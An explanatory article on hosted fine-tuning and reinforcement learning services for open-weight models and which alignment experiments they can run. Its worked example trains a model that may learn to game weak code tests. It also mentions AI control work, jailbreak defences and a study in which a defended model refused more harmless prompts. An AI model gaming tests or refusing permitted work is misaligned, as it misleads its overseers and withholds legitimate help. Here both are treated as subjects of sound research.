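# Hosted fine-tuning and reinforcement learning services for open-weight models as a substitute for a research group's own GPUs

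## What hosted training services do and what the researcher hands over

A hosted training service trains open-weight language models on its own GPUs for customers. Open-weight models, such as those in the Qwen, Llama, Kimi and DeepSeek families, are models whose trained parameters anyone may download, whether or not their training data and code are public. Much research on AI alignment, the study of how to make models behave as their developers and users intend, consists of training a model to misbehave, or to stop misbehaving, and measuring the result. A group that wanted to control every detail of that training used to have to buy or rent GPUs and have someone maintain the software on them. In October 2025, Thinking Machines Lab released Tinker, which lets a researcher write the training procedure on an ordinary computer and have the company's GPUs carry it out. Fireworks AI, Together AI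 and Baseten now sell compatible interfaces. How far such a service can replace a group's own hardware depends on which parts of the training the researcher still controls.

### What training does to a model, and why it needs so much memory

A language model is a function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words, each with an integer code) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Training changes the weights to make some continuations more probable.

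Fine-tuning is further training of a model that its developer has already trained. In supervised fine-tuning, the researcher supplies prompts and the answers the model should give. The training program computes the log-probability of each answer token, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to that token at that position. The loss is the negative average of these log-probabilities. The program then computes the gradient, which for each weight is the rate at which the loss changes when that weight changes. An optimizer adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the program repeats these steps with the next batch of examples.

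Reinforcement learning needs no model answers. The model writes responses of its own, called rollouts, a grader scores them, and the update makes the better ones more probable. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* gives a basic form of the quantity to maximize:

objective = Σₜ (p_learner / p_sampler) · Advₜ

The sum runs over the tokens t of a rollout. Advₜ, the advantage, is the rollout's reward minus the mean reward of several rollouts on the same prompt, so it is positive only when the rollout scores above that mean. One program, the sampler, generates the rollouts, and another, the trainer, computes the gradients. p_sampler is the probability the sampler gave the token when generating it, and p_learner is the probability the trainer gives the same token. The two probabilities can differ because the weights have been updated since the token was generated or because the programs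 do their arithmetic differently, and the fraction corrects for the difference.

Sampling from a model requires enough GPU memory for the weights and some working space. At two bytes per weight, a model with 8 billion parameters takes 16 GB. Training all of its weights takes far more, because the program must also store a gradient for each weight and the two running averages per weight that Adam, the usual optimizer, keeps. It often stores these three numbers at four bytes each, which adds 96 GB for a total of 112 GB, not counting the intermediate results it keeps from the forward computation to calculate the gradients. One Nvidia H100, a common data-centre GPU, has 80 GB. For a model with a trillion parameters, the same calculation gives 14,000 GB. Thinking Machines Lab says that full-parameter training, which updates every weight, usually needs about ten times as many accelerators as sampling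 from the same model.

### Adapters, and how strangers share one model

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this cost. The trainer leaves each weight matrix W as it is and trains a pair of small matrices, B and A, beside it. The model then computes with

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W is an n × n matrix, then B is n × r and A is r × n, where r is the rank. α is a constant. B starts at zero, so the model's behavior is unchanged until the first update. Dividing by r makes the best learning rate (the size of the optimizer's steps) roughly independent of the rank. With α = 32, as in the experiments of *LoRA Without Regret*, and r = 32, Tinker's default, α/r equals 1 and the formula reduces to W + BA, the form used in Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer*.

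A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a typical size in a model of 8 billion parameters, has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 32, B and A have 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 entries each, or 262,144 together, which is about 1.6% of the matrix. In general, the count is r times the sum of the matrix's two dimensions. Thinking Machines Lab counts 0.70 billion adapter parameters on all layers of Llama-3.1-8B at rank 256. The count is proportional to the rank, so rank 32 gives about 88 million, roughly 1.1% of the model. Weights, gradients and Adam's averages for 88 million parameters fit in 1.4 GB even at four bytes per value, compared with the 96 GB in the earlier example.

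LoRA reduces computation less than it reduces memory use. For each weight matrix, a training step does three multiplications of about equal size: one to compute the output, one to pass the gradient back to the layer below, and one to compute the gradient of the matrix itself. Freezing the matrix removes only the third, leaving about two-thirds of the work. This agrees with Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the experiments, which puts LoRA at about 67% of the compute of full fine-tuning.

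A researcher who moves an experiment to LoRA needs to choose the rank and the learning rate with care. For supervised training, the *LoRA Primer* gives a very rough rule that the adapter should have at least as many parameters as the data has answer tokens. By that rule, rank 32 on Llama-3.1-8B is enough for about 88 million answer tokens, which is more than most alignment datasets contain. The company's two pages give different advice on the learning rate. *LoRA Without Regret* found that the best rate for LoRA was about 10 times the best rate for full fine-tuning, while the primer recommends 20 to 100 times, depending on model size, and gives example factors of 32 for a 1-billion-parameter Llama and 128 for a 70-billion one. It is therefore safe to try several rates. Someone who keeps the rate from an old full-parameter script will barely train the adapter, and in an alignment experiment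 the result could be mistaken for evidence that the data had no effect.

Adapters also make a shared service cheap to run. For an input vector x, the layer computes Wx + (α/r)B(Ax). The frozen matrix W is the same for every customer, so a server can batch inputs from many customers, multiply them all by W together, and add to each row the small correction from that customer's own B and A. At two bytes per parameter, a hundred separately fine-tuned copies of an 8-billion-parameter model would fill 1,600 GB, while one copy with a hundred rank-32 adapters needs about 34 GB.

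Training can work the same way. Thinking Machines Lab's *Under the Hood* describes pools of machines that repeat a fixed cycle, each time computing gradients and updates for several LoRA models, often from different users. Other users' work keeps the expensive hardware busy when a researcher has small batches or a slow grader that leaves long gaps between updates. However, a small batch takes as long per step as a large one, and the time for a request depends on how busy the system is. Thinking Machines Lab advises users against setting their own time limits, since a request that normally takes a minute may take much longer without having failed.

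### Job services and training-loop APIs

A simpler form of hosted training, the job service, existed before Tinker. The user submits data or a grader, and the provider runs a fixed training method. One example is Amazon Bedrock, the model platform of Amazon's cloud division, AWS. AWS's *Create and manage fine-tuning jobs for open-weight models using OpenAI APIs* shows a complete reinforcement learning request. The request specifies a model, a training file and a grader, which is a function that the user has written and placed on AWS's Lambda service. It also sets the number of passes over the data, the batch size and a multiplier on the learning rate. While the job runs, the user can follow loss and accuracy and query intermediate checkpoints, which are saved states of the trained weights.

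That is enough for a researcher who wants a model that scores higher on a task. But many alignment experiments need something the request has no field for. A researcher may want to add a penalty to the loss, change the prompts once the model has begun to cheat, or stop every ten steps to run an audit and use the result to decide how to continue. The researcher has to control the training loop, the program that determines what happens at each step, to run these experiments.

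With a training-loop API, the user writes the training loop in Python and calls the provider for each gradient, update and sample. Much more can go wrong, and the user needs to know how reinforcement learning works, though most providers publish ready-made loops to start from. Thinking Machines Lab's collection, the Tinker Cookbook, contains complete training pipelines, built from the API's basic calls, that a user can configure or take apart.

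Fireworks AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that the company stopped taking new managed reinforcement learning jobs on October 1, 2026 and sent users to its newer Training API. Managed reinforcement learning had trained only adapters and had capped the context, the text a model can take in at once, at 32,000 tokens, while the Training API allows up to 524,000. Fireworks still runs managed jobs for supervised fine-tuning and for direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer.

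### One reinforcement learning step, call by call

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model that earns reward for passing weak software tests will learn to write code that recognizes the tests and does nothing else. The researcher can run the training loop on a laptop with no GPU. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker* documentation, the user is responsible for the data, the environment, the loss function and the loop, while the company handles the distributed computation and any hardware failures.

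The step begins with a call to `sample`. The laptop converts a programming problem into token IDs and sends them with a maximum length and a temperature (how random the sampling is). The provider's GPUs generate, say, eight rollouts and return the tokens with their log-probabilities.

Scoring comes next. Tinker has no call for it, so the researcher's own code runs the eight programs against the tests, on the laptop or in an isolated environment elsewhere. Suppose two pass. If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the mean is 0.25, so the two passing rollouts get an advantage of +0.75 and the other six get −0.25. From this step, the provider needs to see only the advantages, and it never sees the tests or any second grader the researcher runs to count the programs that cheat.

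With `forward_backward` the laptop sends back the tokens, the sampler's log-probabilities and the advantages, together with the name of a loss function. The provider runs the model over the tokens, computes the loss and its gradient for the adapter, and adds that gradient to any it has already accumulated. The trainer's log-probabilities for the tokens come back to the laptop. The gradient stays on the provider's machines. (For a loss that the provider does not offer by name, a variant of the call lets the user's code compute the loss from the log-probabilities.)

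`optim_step` carries little more than the settings for Adam, such as a learning rate of 0.0001. The provider then updates A and B in every layer and leaves W unchanged. The sampler still has the old adapter, so the user's code has to request a transfer before the next round. In Tinker, a single method exports the new weights and returns a connection for sampling from them.

Finally, the laptop sends a short `save_state` request, and the provider stores a checkpoint from which training can resume. A careful experimenter does this at intervals so that they can later use the checkpoints to find the step at which the cheating began.

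A training step can finish in a single provider cycle if the script sends the `forward_backward` and `optim_step` requests at once and then waits for both answers. If the script waits for the first answer before it sends `optim_step`, the second request arrives too late for the same cycle, and the step takes three cycles by Thinking Machines Lab's count.

Over a full run, the researcher sends the provider the text of every prompt and rollout, along with the advantages. The provider also holds the only working copy of the adapter until somebody downloads it, and controls the hardware and the numerical details of the computation. The grader, the environment and the source dataset can stay on the researcher's own machines, though the provider sees the batches that the training loop sends. Fireworks AI's *Fireworks Training* describes much the same division and adds that the company keeps checkpoints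 and training logs on a 30-day cycle. Both Fireworks and Thinking Machines Lab promise not to train their own models on customers' data. These are the sellers' own statements, so a group that works with sensitive material will want them in a contract.

### The providers

InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025) reported Tinker's release in October 2025. The service opened as a private beta with a waitlist and was free at first. In its launch statement, Thinking Machines Lab named four groups that were already using it. One was Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, which had used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-32B on tasks in AI control, the study of how to get safe work out of a model that may be trying to subvert its overseers. Thinking Machines Lab ended the waitlist on December 12, 2025, when it announced general availability in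 *Tinker*. According to the company's *One Year of Tinker* (2026), it started with 14 text-only models from the Qwen and Llama families and has since added more than 20, and the models now range from 4 billion to a trillion parameters. Tinker trains only LoRA adapters.

Fireworks AI, which first became known for running open-weight models for other companies' products, offers serverless and dedicated training through its Training API. The API became generally available in or around September 2026. The announcement, *Own your intelligence*, is undated, but the page for a company webinar on September 10 includes the same news. The serverless option trains LoRA adapters on shared machines, charges by the token and accepts code written for Tinker. The dedicated option gives each customer a separate trainer, charges by the GPU-hour and can update every weight, even in the largest mixture-of-experts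 models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. A small academic group can start on the serverless option in minutes, but full-parameter training may take longer to arrange because dedicated capacity requires a consultation with Fireworks staff first.

Together AI has sold fine-tuning as a job service for some time. Users upload a dataset, see a cost estimate before the job starts, and can export the finished model to Hugging Face, the main public repository for open-weight models. The company now also offers a training-loop API, for which it gives no launch date. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* describes one reinforcement learning step as five calls: `sample`, `your_reward`, `forward_backward`, `optim_step` and `weights_sync`. The user supplies the reward function, and `weights_sync` transfers the weights from the trainer to the sampler. With this API, the customer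 reserves whole GPUs and pays by the minute, so a research group shares them only among its own experiments. It can run several LoRA experiments on the same reservation, each in its own session, at no extra hourly cost. Full-weight training is available for some models.

Baseten's Loops has the same basic calls and is also compatible with Tinker. At launch, it ran only on dedicated machines, and Baseten complained that identical runs on shared platforms could take minutes one day and hours the next. Baseten has since added a shared option.

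### What an alignment experiment may need

Some experiments depend on a specific training objective, such as a loss that rewards a model for good answers and penalizes it for drifting from its original behaviour. If a service's interface cannot compute that loss, the researcher cannot run the experiment there, even if the service is cheap and pleasant to use.

Others need the trained weights themselves. A researcher may want to give a deliberately misaligned model to another team to audit, add noise to its parameters to see whether this reveals a hidden ability, or train it further with different software.

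Researchers who study a model's internals need its activations, the vectors it computes at each layer and token position. A common method is to train a simple classifier on these vectors, for example to distinguish honest answers from deceptive ones. The calls described above return tokens and log-probabilities but not activations, so researchers have to get those another way.

If the result is to count as evidence, other people should be able to repeat the run. A group with its own GPUs mostly needs to keep the code, the data and the base model. On a hosted service, the provider must also still offer the base model a year later, and its machines must still compute the same numbers.

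## Which training objectives the interfaces can compute

A provider's machines can compute a gradient only for a loss that the interface can express. For common losses, the user sends the loss's name and a few numbers per token. For any other loss, the user's computer calculates the value and sends back what the provider needs to finish computing the gradient. Together, these two methods cover far more alignment work than the named losses alone. Some well-known techniques still do not fit, including latent adversarial training, which can run on a single GPU.

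### Tinker's built-in losses

Thinking Machines' *Loss Functions* lists seven losses that a user can select in `forward_backward`: `cross_entropy`, `importance_sampling`, `ppo`, `cispo`, `dro`, `gspo` and `stable_reinforce`, which is still in alpha. (The company's early documentation had only the first three.) The user packs each training sequence into a Datum, an object that holds the input tokens, the token that should come next at each position, and whatever numbers the loss needs there. A built-in loss is computed for each sequence from its Datum alone, so it cannot compare one answer with another. In reinforcement learning, the user's code compares rollouts earlier, when it computes the advantages.

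`cross_entropy` is the supervised loss:

L = −Σₜ wₜ log p(xₜ)

Here p(xₜ) is the probability that the trainer gives to the target token xₜ after the tokens before it. The weight wₜ is normally 0 for prompt tokens and 1 for answer tokens. Tinker sums over tokens, whereas many training programs average over them, so an answer of 1,000 tokens counts ten times as much as one of 100. To make every answer count equally, a researcher has to divide each answer's weights by its length. Porting a script from a program that averages, without adjusting for this difference, changes the experiment.

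The simplest reinforcement learning loss is `importance_sampling`:

L = −Σₜ rₜAₜ, where rₜ = p(xₜ)/q(xₜ)

Aₜ is the advantage, and q(xₜ) is the probability the sampler assigned to the token. This is the objective from *LoRA Without Regret* with its sign reversed, because an optimizer minimizes. Thinking Machines' *Importance Sampling* justifies the ratio with a formula for whole responses, in which p(x)/q(x) is the product of all the token ratios. The code on the same page applies each token's ratio to that token alone. The two methods give the same gradient when the trainer and sampler agree exactly, but their gradients differ more as the rollouts get staler, so the per-token correction is an approximation.

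`ppo` limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the model. With the default limits, the loss in Thinking Machines' *PPO* is:

L = −Σₜ min(rₜAₜ, clip(rₜ, 0.8, 1.2)·Aₜ)

The clip function limits the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2, and the user can change both limits. If a token with an advantage of +0.75 has become 1.5 times as likely since the sampler produced it, the unclipped term is 1.125 and the clipped term is 0.9. The minimum is 0.9, a constant, so the token no longer contributes any gradient and the loss stops raising its probability. If the advantage is −0.25 instead, the terms are −0.375 and −0.3. The minimum is now the unclipped term, so the loss keeps lowering the probability of a token that should have become less likely.

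`cispo` also clips the ratio, but uses the result as a fixed multiplier on log p(xₜ), so every token keeps some gradient. Its default range is 0 to 4. Thinking Machines' *CISPO* warns against a positive lower limit when the sampler lags behind the trainer. A lower limit of 0.8 gives too much weight to tokens that the model has since made less likely. This can widen the gap between trainer and sampler, which pushes more tokens below the limit. `dro` adds a squared penalty on the difference between the two log-probabilities, `gspo` clips one ratio for the whole response, and `stable_reinforce` is meant for runs in which trainer and sampler diverge.

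None of the descriptions includes a penalty for drifting from the original model, which alignment experiments often use. Thinking Machines puts that penalty into the reward. In its simplest form, the user's code subtracts β(log q(xₜ) − log p_ref(xₜ)) from the advantage of each token, where p_ref is the original model's probability and β sets the strength. The server receives an ordinary list of advantages. Users can make many other modifications the same way, such as a deduction when a monitoring model flags a rollout as deceptive, or a bonus for short answers.

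### What the other services offer by name

Baseten's list for Loops is slightly longer. It shares `cross_entropy`, `importance_sampling`, `ppo`, `cispo` and `dro` with Tinker and adds three others. `dppo` drops a token from the gradient once its probability has moved too far in the direction indicated by its advantage. `score_centered_reinforce` uses the sampler's record of candidate tokens at each position, by default the 128 most likely. `dpo`, which is in beta, implements direct preference optimization and takes the chosen and rejected answers in alternating order. Availability can also depend on the model. For example, the long-context configuration of GLM 5.3 supports neither `cross_entropy` nor `dpo`.

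Fireworks AI's *Loss Functions* describes `cross_entropy` as a built-in loss and gives three methods for the company's ready-made reinforcement learning recipe. `grpo` clips each token's probability ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2, and `dapo` clips it to between 0.8 and 1.28. The higher ceiling lets the probability of good but unlikely tokens rise faster. `grpo` also includes a small penalty for drifting from the original model, which `dapo` omits. `gspo-token` uses a ratio for the whole response and clips it to between 0.9997 and 1.0004.

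Together AI advertises "GRPO, PPO, or custom losses" for its hosted training loop. It also publishes xorl, an open-source training server with three named losses, which may differ from those in the hosted product. Losses with the same name can have different formulas in different systems. According to Together AI's *Loss Functions*, xorl's `importance_sampling` takes the importance weights from the user, keeps them within a narrow band around 1, and averages over tokens. Tinker's loss of the same name computes the ratios itself, leaves them unbounded, and sums over tokens. However, Together AI's *RL Training* contradicts *Loss Functions* by describing xorl's version as having no clipping. Anyone moving an experiment between services should compare the formulas, and preferably also the gradients on a small example.

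Job services offer much less control over the training objective. Together AI's service, like Amazon Bedrock's, takes a training file, a base model and settings, but not a loss function. The file can hold conversations, instructions, preference pairs or plain text, and the user can mask or weight parts of each example. This gives the user some control, but they have to set those weights before the job starts.

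### How a custom loss reaches the provider's GPUs

For all other objectives, Tinker, Fireworks and Baseten provide `forward_backward_custom`. The user writes a Python function that takes log-probabilities and returns a single number, the loss L. Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* explains that the client software does not upload this function to the provider, because a little calculus makes the upload unnecessary.

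The laptop first sends the tokens. The server runs the model over them and returns the log-probability of each target token, ℓₜ = log p(xₜ). On the laptop, the user's function computes L from these numbers, and PyTorch, the usual Python library for machine learning, computes the derivatives

gₜ = ∂L/∂ℓₜ

Each gₜ is the rate at which the loss changes when the log-probability of token t changes. The laptop then sends the tokens again together with the gₜ. The server treats the gₜ as constants and backpropagates a much simpler loss, the surrogate:

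S = Σₜ gₜℓₜ

By the chain rule, the gradient of L with respect to the model's weights θ is

∇L = Σₜ (∂L/∂ℓₜ) ∇ℓₜ = Σₜ gₜ∇ℓₜ = ∇S

The server therefore computes the exact gradient of the user's loss without access to the loss function. L and S usually have different values, and their gradients are equal only at the current weights, so the user's code has to compute new gₜ at every step.

S is weighted `cross_entropy` with wₜ = −gₜ. Tinkex, a third-party version of the Tinker client, builds the second request with the negative derivatives as weights. At each step, a custom loss therefore amounts to supervised fine-tuning with weights that the user's code has just recalculated, which a job service with fixed data weights cannot do.

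Direct preference optimization, or DPO, shows the procedure at work. Its loss for one pair of answers is

L = −log σ(β[(ℓ_c − ℓ_c,ref) − (ℓ_r − ℓ_r,ref)])

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). ℓ_c is the log-probability of the whole chosen answer, the sum over its tokens, and ℓ_r is the same for the rejected answer. The values marked "ref" come from the original model, and the user needs to collect them only once, before training.

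In this example, β is 0.1, the default in Fireworks AI's example code. Training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer to 2 nats (units of natural logarithm) above the reference, making it e², or about 7.4, times as likely. The rejected answer is 1 nat below its reference. The scaled margin is 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3. Since σ(0.3) = 0.574, the loss is −log 0.574 = 0.554. Its derivative is −β(1 − σ(0.3)) = −0.0426 with respect to ℓ_c and +0.0426 with respect to ℓ_r. Because ℓ_c and ℓ_r are plain sums over tokens, every token of the chosen answer gets gₜ = −0.0426 and every token of the rejected answer gets +0.0426, so the optimizer makes the chosen tokens more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

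At the start of training, the margin is zero, the loss is log 2 (0.693), and the coefficients are ±0.05. If the scaled margin grew to 3, the coefficients would shrink to about ±0.005, so pairs that the model already separates well have little further effect on it.

Writing out gₜ is also a good way to catch mistakes, and there is one in Fireworks AI's documentation. The company's example of a GRPO loss with a penalty for drifting from the reference model adds the term β Σₜ (ℓₜ − ℓₜ,ref), with β set to 0.001. The derivative with respect to ℓₜ is β, whatever the reference log-probability is. The reference model has dropped out of the gradient, and all that remains is a deduction of 0.001 from every advantage. On tokens sampled from the current model, even this averages to nothing, because

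Σᵥ p(v) ∇log p(v) = ∇ Σᵥ p(v) = ∇1 = 0

with the sum running over all tokens v in the vocabulary. A researcher who copied this code to ask whether staying close to the original model prevents cheating would be training without any such constraint. Replacing the term with (β/2) Σₜ (ℓₜ − ℓₜ,ref)² mends it, since the derivative is then β(ℓₜ − ℓₜ,ref) and grows with the drift. Putting the penalty into the reward also works.

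Baseten's built-in reinforcement learning losses can account for the temperature used to sample the rollouts and any cut-off that excluded unlikely tokens. A custom loss does not receive those settings, so Baseten tells users of custom losses to sample at temperature 1 with no cut-off. This ensures that the sampler's log-probabilities and the trainer's refer to the same distribution.

### What the detour costs

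Thinking Machines and Fireworks AI both say that a custom loss takes 1.5 times the computation of an ordinary `forward_backward` call and up to 3 times as long. The 1.5 figure fits LoRA, where the forward and backward passes take about the same amount of computation, so an extra forward pass adds about half. In full-parameter training, the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so an extra forward pass should add only about a third.

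Thinking Machines attributes the longer wait to how its system schedules these operations. Part of the reason is probably that the laptop cannot send the gₜ until it has received the log-probabilities, so the work takes more than one of Tinker's fixed cycles.

The effect of this slowdown depends on the experiment. In reinforcement learning with long rollouts, sampling and grading may take 80% of each step. If the remaining 20% takes three times as long, the whole step takes 1.4 times as long. A DPO run on a fixed dataset does no sampling, so it would take nearly three times as long. Users can avoid the slowdown if the coefficients do not depend on the trainer's current log-probabilities, because their code can then calculate the coefficients in advance and pass them to a built-in loss as weights or advantages.

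### Which alignment objectives fit

The interface can compute an objective if the objective depends on the weights only through the log-probabilities of tokens that the user specifies, and if the model takes only text or other input that the service accepts. The objective can be any differentiable function of those log-probabilities. It can combine many sequences, use another model's outputs or read human ratings from a file. A score that is not differentiable, such as whether a program passes its tests, can still be used as a reward.

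| Objective | Does it fit? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on good or deliberately bad answers | Yes | Built-in `cross_entropy` |
| Reinforcement learning with the researcher's own grader or monitor | Yes | The score becomes an advantage |
| DPO and other preference losses | Yes | They use the log-probabilities of whole answers |
| Unlikelihood terms | Yes | They use the log-probability of an unwanted token |
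| Losses over a few candidate tokens | Yes | The user can request several tokens per position |
| Divergence over the full vocabulary | Approximately | The server returns only the requested tokens |
| Losses on the final hidden state | On Fireworks, in preview | A special mode returns one vector per sequence |
| Losses on intermediate activations | No | No training call returns them |
| Training with perturbed activations | No | No call accepts a perturbation |
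| Penalties on individual weights | No | They do not act through log-probabilities |
| Gradient masking for chosen weights | No | The gradient stays on the server |
| Second-order methods | No | They need derivatives of the gradient |

An unlikelihood term trains a model away from a particular token. The usual form is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the unwanted token, and its derivative with respect to log p is p/(1 − p). The derivative is 1 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.01, so the term has little effect once the model has mostly stopped producing the token. Reversing the sign of the supervised loss would instead keep the derivative at 1 however small p became, which can badly damage the model's ordinary behavior.

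Losses over a few candidate tokens suit multiple-choice questions, including those that ask a model about its own values or intentions. Thinking Machines gives an example with four answer letters. The user requests the log-probabilities of all four at the last position and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If the rescaled values are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, and the second letter, B, is correct, the coefficients on the log-probabilities are 0.5, −0.75, 0.125 and 0.125. These sum to zero, so the loss changes the balance among the letters without pushing the model to answer with a letter. An ordinary supervised loss on B would also push the model to answer with a letter, which may be undesirable if the experiment is meant to change only the model's preference.

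Divergences over the full vocabulary are harder to compute. Researchers often want the trained model to keep the original model's next-token distribution on harmless text. The exact penalty for departing from it is a sum over every token in the vocabulary, and Qwen3 has 151,936 of them. At four bytes each, the log-probabilities for one position take about 608 kilobytes, so an answer of 1,000 tokens would send 608 megabytes to the laptop. Thinking Machines' *Cross Entropy* instead describes requests for K chosen tokens per position. A user could take the 20 tokens that the original model considers most likely and group the rest into one category, with probability 1 minus the sum of the 20. This gives a proper divergence that never exceeds the exact one. It constrains the total probability of the rare tokens but not how that probability is divided among them, which an experiment about rare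 behavior might need to control.

Some methods for preserving old abilities estimate how important each weight is and penalize moving the important ones away from their original values. No choice of gₜ can express this penalty, because it depends directly on the weights and not on the probability of any token. The nearest available option is weight decay, which Fireworks AI's *Core Concepts* shows as a setting in the optimizer call. Weight decay shrinks all the trained parameters by the same rule. With LoRA, this pulls the adapter toward zero and therefore the model toward the original, but the user cannot protect some weights more than others.

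Gradient masking has a similar difficulty. A researcher may want text about a dangerous subject to change only one block of weights, so that deleting the block later removes the knowledge. Setting gₜ to zero removes a token's contribution to the gradient for the whole model, and no value of gₜ removes it for every block except one. The researcher would have to edit the gradient between the backward pass and the optimizer's update, when it exists only on the provider's machines.

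Second-order methods come up in work on tamper resistance, which tries to produce open-weight models that stay safe when someone fine-tunes them to be harmful. The developer simulates the attacker's update and adjusts the starting weights θ so that the attack fails. If the attacker takes one gradient descent step of size η on a loss L_a, the developer minimizes L(θ − η∇L_a(θ)), where L is the developer's own loss. The gradient with respect to θ is (I − ηH)∇L, where ∇L is taken at the attacked weights, I is the identity matrix and H is the matrix of second derivatives of L_a. The surrogate provides only first derivatives, and the interfaces have no call that multiplies a vector by H.

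### Latent adversarial training, step by step

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. One defense is to search for such prompts and train the model on them. Latent adversarial training instead disturbs the model's activations directly, in whatever direction most encourages bad behavior, and trains the model to behave well regardless.

Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, used an unusually small version. Their training data consisted of 66 statements from a public collection of personality-test items, such as "I insult people", each paired with the reply "I do not agree with this statement". They froze Qwen3-8B and trained a LoRA adapter of rank 64. Each training step went as follows:

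1. The program runs the model on a batch of statements and adds a perturbation, δ, to the activations at the embedding layer (where tokens become vectors) and at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30.
2. It calculates how likely the model is to give the wrong reply, agreement, and backpropagates to find how that depends on δ.
3. It moves δ a little way in the direction that makes agreement more likely, while keeping its length, the L2 norm, to at most 6. It repeats the calculation and the move until it has done 16 rounds.
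4. With δ still in place, it updates the adapter four times to make the correct reply, disagreement, more likely.

The team stopped after 30 such steps, or 480 adjustments of the perturbations and 120 updates of the adapter, because the model's general abilities began to suffer beyond that point. Almost no attacks then succeeded on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, whether they used direct requests or any of five jailbreak methods, even though the model had seen no harmful requests in this training. The model did become somewhat more overcautious, refusing 66% of harmless prompts that merely look toxic, up from 53%. The usual form of the method, trained on explicit harmful requests, refused 99% of them at a comparable level of safety. The experiments covered only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the team did not build an attack aimed specifically at its defence.

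A researcher cannot repeat this on Tinker, although the data and the adapter would be no problem. The first step fails because a Datum carries tokens and numbers for the loss and has no place for a vector to add at layer 8. The second step needs the derivative of the loss with respect to δ. The provider's GPUs compute derivatives with respect to activations during any `forward_backward` call, since backpropagation has to pass through the upper layers to reach the adapters in the lower ones, but no call returns these derivatives. The final step also fails, because the adapter has to learn while the perturbation is present.

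Merzouk and colleagues write that latent adversarial training needs access to hidden states and gradients, which rules out proprietary models available only through an API. An open-weight model behind a training-loop API has the same limitation, even though anyone can download its weights. A hosted service could run the older defence, in which the researcher searches for adversarial prompts and trains the model to refuse them. That would test resistance only to the prompts the search found, and the team describes perturbing activations as far more efficient.

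The hosted service would have saved very little in this case anyway, because each run took minutes on one GPU. A group can rent a machine for an hour and change the model's code itself. The restriction will matter more for a model of several hundred billion parameters, which needs more than one GPU.

### Whether hidden states or dedicated machines widen the choice

Fireworks AI's version of `forward_backward_custom` also lets the user request embeddings in place of log-probabilities. The server returns one vector h for each sequence, which is either the average of the hidden states or the hidden state at the last token. The user's code computes a loss from these vectors and sends back the derivatives ∂L/∂h, and the server completes the gradient by the chain rule, as before.

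Fireworks AI's *Fine Tuning Your Own Embeddings Model* describes the feature as a preview and applies it to Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a model that turns text into vectors for search. Each vector is the final hidden state of the last token and contains on the order of 4,096 numbers, so a batch of 64 sequences requires sending about 262,000 numbers in each direction. The company says this traffic dominates the time per step for large batches. It offers two faster modes, one that returns only the similarities between texts and another that computes one standard loss entirely on the server.

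To check the results, Fireworks AI ran the same recipe with open-source software on a single GPU. On a legal search task, the hosted version scored 0.644 on a ranking measure with a maximum of 1, and the single-GPU version scored 0.639. This is the seller's own test, but it suggests that splitting the calculation between client and server gives about the right answer.

An alignment researcher could use this mode to pull the vector for a disguised harmful request toward the vector for the same request in plain words, in the hope that the model will then refuse both. The published example uses an embedding model, so it would be wise to test first whether the mode works on the chat model. Many methods that train on a model's representations use the middle layers, which the mode does not return. It also does not let the user add a perturbation, so latent adversarial training remains impossible.

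The input-type parameter in Baseten's custom-loss call accepts only the value "logprobs". Tinker's custom losses also receive only log-probabilities. In all three services the user's loss function runs on the user's own machine, and none of them documents a way to run a customer's code inside the trainer. Thinking Machines invites users to suggest custom losses that others might find useful, and it may add them to the built-in list. That could make a popular loss faster, but the company decides which losses to add, and this would not help with an unusual experiment.

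Paying for dedicated machines gives the user little more control over the training computation. Fireworks AI's dedicated option comes with recipes for distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's token probabilities, but the user still controls the trainer through the same Tinker-compatible client. In full-parameter training, the coefficients gₜ produce a gradient for every weight in the model, but the user cannot edit that gradient, just as on the shared service. The same limit applies to GPUs reserved from Together AI, because the company runs the trainer there too. A group that likes this way of working but needs to perturb activations could install xorl on rented GPUs and modify its source code, but it would then have to maintain the training software itself.

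## What can be taken out: weights, adapters and activations

No training call returns a model's intermediate activations, so a researcher who wants to study them has to download the trained weights and run the model on another machine. After a LoRA run, the download is just the adapter, often a few hundred megabytes, which the researcher can combine with the public base weights to rebuild the full model.

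### What each provider lets users download

Thinking Machines' *Manage Checkpoints* describes three ways to save a Tinker run. `save_state` stores the adapter and Adam's running averages, so that training can resume on Tinker. `save_weights_for_sampler` stores only the adapter, for generating text on Tinker. `save_weights_external` writes a copy for use outside Tinker, which the user downloads through temporary links, one per file.

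According to Thinking Machines' *tinker checkpoint*, the download command accepts external checkpoints and `save_state` checkpoints but not sampler checkpoints. Thinking Machines' *Merge into a HuggingFace Model* and *Tutorial 502* still start by downloading a sampler checkpoint, so a researcher who follows them could finish a run without a checkpoint the current command accepts. To download a `save_state` checkpoint, the command first makes a temporary export, which starts a training session on the base model. Downloading is therefore safer well before the provider retires that model.

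In the example listing on the same page, a training checkpoint takes 306 MB and a sampler checkpoint 102 MB. This threefold difference would be expected if the training checkpoint holds the adapter plus Adam's two averages for each parameter. Thinking Machines describes the exported files only as weights, and its older *Downloading Weights* lists just the adapter and its configuration, so the optimizer state apparently stays on Tinker.

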